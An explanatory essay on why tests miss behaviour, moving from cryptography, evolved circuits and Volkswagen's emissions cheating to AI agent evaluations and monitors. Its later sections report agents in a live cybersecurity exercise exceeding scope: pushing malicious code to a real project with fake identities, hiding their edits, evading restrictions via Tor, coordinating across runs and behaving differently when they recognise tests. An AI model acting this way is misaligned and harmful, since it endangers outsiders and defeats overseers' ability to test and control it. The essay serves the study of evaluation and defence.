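Suppose a scheme tolerates leaks of up to 128 bits between key updates. Engineers measure the leakage at 0.01 bits per operation and update the key every 10,000 operations, so they expect 100 bits to leak between updates. If the device also leaks 0.01 bits per operation through a channel they did not measure, the total is 200 bits and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof covers leaks through unknown channels, but someone still has to establish how much those channels leak.

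Researchers can also restrict the kind of leak instead of its amount. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* explains that in Micali and Reyzin's model, parts of the key that the device is not using at the time cannot leak. This assumption about hardware allows unlimited leakage overall, but an attack that reads a computer's memory directly would violate it.

There are limits to how much freedom a model can allow the attacker. Rothblum explains that no tool can turn every secure program into one that withstands leaks if the attacker may obtain even one bit of arbitrary information about the program's internals each time it runs. Mathematicians have constructed functions for which anyone who holds a program that computes the function can work out a certain bit of its secret key, but that bit looks random to someone who sees only inputs and outputs. However the tool rewrites the program,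 the attacker can choose that bit as the one to leak. Such tools do exist for narrower kinds of leak, such as when an attacker can read a limited number of wires in a circuit.

Kalai and Reyzin (2019), in *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, say only that the field has provable defences against some side-channel attacks. Rothblum doubts that the field's models realistically describe all side-channel attacks.

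OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it redesigned its research systems. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a new architecture designed on the assumption that an attacker could take over any individual workload, service or machine, including through flaws nobody has found yet. Several independent layers of protection are meant to contain the damage. With this design, OpenAI would not have needed to know about the flaw in the package server. The layers do need to be independent, so that defeating one doesn't help an agent defeat the next. In July, the agents got as far as they did by using each weakness to reach another.

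## What testing in the real world adds and what it still misses

The storeroom company could test a real cart on the real floor instead of using its simulator. The test would include the door's sensor even if nobody had thought of it. A physical trial can include channels that nobody listed, which is how Layzell's circuits came to use an oscilloscope and the radio waves in the room. But a physical trial covers only one place and time, and any damage it reveals is real.

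### Ten chips in one laboratory

Thompson wanted to keep evolving circuits on physical hardware without tying them to one chip at one temperature. He planned to use about ten nominally identical chips from separate manufacturing batches, so that they would differ as much as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltage would vary too. Every candidate circuit would run on all the chips and be scored on how well it did across all the conditions. The chips would work in parallel, so the search would take no longer than before.

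Thompson warned that varying the test conditions might not make evolved circuits robust, because he could not expose them to every combination of conditions. He and Layzell later tried it, and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000) reports an evolved tone discriminator that worked on several chips in deliberately different conditions. Varying the test therefore made evolved circuits less fragile.

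Ten sets of conditions are still a small sample. If a circuit fails in 5% of the conditions it will meet in use, ten conditions picked at random will all miss the problem about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Ten clean results rule out, with 95% confidence, only a circuit that fails in more than 26% of conditions. Even that holds only for chips that were not used in the search, because the winner's score on the ten chips used to select it is biased upwards, like the score of the best policy in a set of simulators.

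A larger problem is that the ten chips may share the same surroundings. If they are all in one laboratory, a circuit that depends on radio waves from the laboratory's computers may work on all ten. Thompson planned to vary temperature and voltage because he knew they mattered. An experimenter can also vary conditions that nobody has thought of by moving the whole apparatus to another building, where the wiring, the nearby machines and much else will be different.

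### Slipping through a test by chance

More trials help only if the system behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere, and Ofria's self-copying programs did not. Even after he randomized the test's inputs, fast mutants passed the test by performing their speed-boosting tasks only part of the time.

A simplified calculation shows why this worked. Suppose a program performs such a task with probability $p$ on each occasion, and the harness removes it if it does so during a test. To benefit, the program must skip the task in the test and then perform it in the normal environment. If there are $k$ tests in a row, the probability of this is

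$$p\,(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{which is highest when } p = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Lehman and colleagues give the example of a program that performs the task half the time. This is the best strategy for getting past one test, and it succeeds 25% of the time. With ten tests, the best strategy is to perform the task about 9% of the time, which succeeds only 3.5% of the time. A program that rarely performs the task also gains less from it. Repeating the test therefore reduces the problem considerably, but in a large population a few programs will still get through.

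Ofria's final remedy was to track copying rates in the normal environment. Programs then had nothing to gain by behaving differently in the test, because he measured the same faster copying that benefited them.

### Diesel cars on rollers and on the road

Volkswagen's engineers exploited a similar weakness in the American test for exhaust emissions, in which a car drives on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, reported road tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit on the rollers. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit on the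 road, so ordinary driving could not by itself explain the excess.

The US Environmental Protection Agency described the cause in a notice of violation in September 2015. Software in the cars detected official tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, a car's wheels turn for many minutes while nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it made them less effective, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

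The roller tests used real cars and real measurements, but the regulators wrongly assumed that a car would behave the same way on rollers as on a road, although its ordinary sensors could tell the two apart. Like Ofria, the researchers found the discrepancy by measuring in the environment where the behaviour mattered.

### What malware analysts advise

Malware analysts have faced this problem for decades. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what it does, but many of these programs first look for signs of a sandbox and do nothing harmful if they find any. Analysts call this kind of check a "red pill" and a measure that hides the sandbox a "blue pill".

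*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies this experience to AI agents without claiming that they are malware. Its argument does not require an agent to have a lasting goal, because training or the wording of a prompt could also make the agent behave differently under test. Each tool gives the agent another way to recognise a test. Files may reveal parts of the harness, a list of running processes may show the monitoring software, and a network connection lets the agent compare what it sees with the outside world.

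One recommendation is to run the same task in several versions of the harness, with different tools, delays and logging, and to report the worst result. This is cautious, but it can overstate how often the agent misbehaves. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the harness, and testers try 20 versions with ten runs each, there is an 83% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 20% or more. Testers can rerun the worst version to check whether the harness made a difference.

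Aonzo and colleagues also suggest "shadow executions", in which an agent uses realistic services but a person or a dummy system intercepts anything irreversible. This works well for actions such as bank transfers, where a plausible receipt may be all the agent needs to see. Interception is harder when the agent's next step depends on how the world reacts. If an agent sends a message to a stranger and the harness blocks it, somebody has to invent the reply, and the test then relies on a model of the stranger.

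They also advise treating an agent's probing of its environment as a warning sign, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after deployment. A later audit can catch behaviour that an agent didn't show until it was in use.

Research from 2025 suggests that these precautions are worth taking. Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, and others in which this ability grew predictably with model size. They call the evidence preliminary. A model whose internal activity differs between tests and real use may still behave the same way in both.

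If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, clean results are much weaker evidence. Suppose 300 runs show no misbehaviour, which would normally put an upper limit of about 1% on the misbehaviour rate, with 95% confidence. If the model recognised the test in 270 of them and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit for those situations is then 9.5%.

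### An open connection, on purpose

A test on the live internet can avoid many of the clues that reveal a simulation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise that gave AI agents live internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a capable human attacker would have this access and that the agents needed it to download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks.

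In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

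The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team discovered the attack on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, when a general monitor for unusual traffic detected that the agent had used the anonymity network Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself.

AISI had thought of the internet as a source of tools and did not anticipate that agents would use it to act on people. OpenAI had made a similar mistake about its package server in the ExploitGym incident, but in AISI's case the agents did not have to break out of anything.

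The nine runs, about one in five of the 43, were not all independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the attacks, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the correct prompt.

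### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this belief had caused the attack by resuming the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). During long runs, the agent's software periodically replaces the record of past work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

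Once about four statements were added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 statements it continued the attack in all 25 trials. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The size of the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

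The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials, down from 25. The researchers find the remaining attacks concerning, but the drop is at least as informative, because it suggests that an explicit prohibition was far more effective than facts that left the model to draw its own conclusion. The original exercise had no such prohibition, and AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

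When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although it really was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks. However, they had little information about the training and relied heavily on the model's own account of its thinking.

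Besides recognising tests, a model may also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models in internal use at the company showed signs of believing they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time. So when an agent attacks a target it calls simulated, a tester cannot assume that it would not attack a real one.

### Newer models attacked less and suspected more

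To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and what its reasoning mainly mentioned when it stopped short:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
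| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might carry it out.

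Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra is even harder to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

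XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. In an earlier assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had declined across its released models and suggested that changes to its training had caused the decline. Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic knows more about the training, but AISI's objection applies to any test that newer models can recognise.

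Other tests of Mythos 5.1 gave much less reassuring results. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also often continued the attack when AISI replayed the July incident. These tests counted different actions, and the replay started with an attack already under way, so the figures are not directly comparable. But because Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3% in one simulation and about 30% in another, any attack rate quoted for it has to come with a description of the test.

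AISI's simulations are much safer than its live exercise, and AISI used the same method to test GPT-6 Astra before release. The simulations also reproduced the attack often enough for researchers to study it. But the researchers wrote these scenarios after the live exercise had shown them what to include, much as Layzell could simulate his gate once he knew that the oscilloscope was part of it.

### What a live test costs

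Testing with a live internet connection revealed behaviour that AISI had not anticipated, and AISI then tightened its rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that deliberate internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI staff must now justify such access each time.

The conflict between realism and safety is hard to avoid because a live test reveals a harmful behaviour by letting it happen. If an agent attacks outsiders in a share $p$ of its runs, testers need about $3/p$ runs for a 95% chance of seeing an attack. Over that many runs they should expect

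$$\frac{3}{p} \times p = 3$$

attacks, however rare the behaviour is. In a simulation those attacks hurt nobody. Live tests are even less suitable for measuring rates precisely. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and at that rate 3,000 live runs would include about 246 in which an agent acted against real people or organisations.

A live test that goes wrong can also reduce later testing by outsiders. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after the incidents, and that it kept a new model out of the UK's pre-release tests.

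As a compromise, the storeroom company could keep the trial safe by running real carts at night, when no staff are present. It would discover the cart that opens the door with its infrared pulses, but not the cart that waits for a member of staff to open the door and then follows them through, because that strategy needs staff to be there.

### Letting a system out in stages

A developer can test first in simulation, then on isolated real equipment, and then with a few users or outside connections. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

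Deploying an agent in stages limits how much damage a surprise can do. It is less useful for predicting surprises, because each stage introduces channels that the previous one lacked. A month of good behaviour without a network connection is weak evidence about what an agent will do once it has one. The benefit of staging therefore depends on how quickly somebody can detect trouble and return the agent to the previous stage.

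Developers have tried to shorten that delay. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape the test environment and ends the task. If such a monitor stops 90% of attacks before they reach anyone, the expected number that reach someone during a live test falls from three to 0.3.

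However, a monitor can have the same blind spots as the system it watches. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A monitor that checks where data is going does not depend on the model's explanation, and that kind of monitor caught the agent in AISI's case.

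### Removing channels instead of listing them

Testers can also reduce what they have to foresee. If they know in advance what software a task needs, they can copy it onto the machine before the run and leave out the package server and the network connection. They then don't have to work out everything an agent could do with either one. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it cut off most outbound internet traffic, as Fortune reports.

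Removing a connection is usually more reliable than restricting its use. A rule that allows downloads and forbids uploads depends on every program that enforces it, and even a download request sends some information out. Where a connection has to stay, testers can borrow from over-approximation and assume that an agent will use it in any physically possible way. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AISI's own tests, saying that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

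Each removal also makes the test less realistic. Tasks that require current information or unfamiliar software become impossible, and AISI thinks impossible tasks encourage models to break rules. At least one channel must remain so that testers can see the results.

### Scores that cannot be right

A tester can spot an exploit from an unusually high score without knowing how it was achieved. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for lens systems, run by Christian Gagné and others, that found a design twice as good as the best from an earlier method. One lens in the design was more than 20 metres thick. In another case, Peter Krčah was breeding simulated creatures to jump, and some very tall ones scored nearly ten times higher than before. They turned out to be poles that flipped over, which lifted the part whose height he was measuring.

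Both results gave somebody a reason to look more closely. A tester can make this check systematic by calculating in advance the best score that physics or logic allows, such as the shortest possible time to cross a storeroom, and investigating anything better. A tester can also include tasks with no legitimate solution, since a correct answer to one proves that the agent found another route. But the ExploitGym agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so these tasks may provoke the behaviour they are meant to detect, and they belong in an environment with no outside connection.

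The check misses any exploit that gives a believable result. For example, Volkswagen's laboratory figures were well within what a clean diesel car could achieve. Similarly, the cart that opens the door arrives early, but no earlier than a cart could without the panel.

### Stating what a result rests on

A test result is easier to use if the tester reports the conditions with it. For AISI's exercise, that could mean reporting that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with open internet access, no misuse filters, no instruction to leave outsiders alone and, in some runs, a faulty prompt. Readers can then conclude less about ordinary use than the rate alone seems to allow, but another laboratory can see which conditions to vary to find out which one mattered.

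A statement of the tester's assumptions can include only those the tester is aware of making, but it gives other people something to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first searched runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The search missed a set of runs that had also been online, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. One of these runs contained a fourth intrusion.

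Testers can check their assumption that a machine is offline by trying to reach an outside address from it before every run. This check would probably have exposed the misconfigured connection in Anthropic's tests, but not the route through OpenAI's package server, which opened only when an agent attacked the server.
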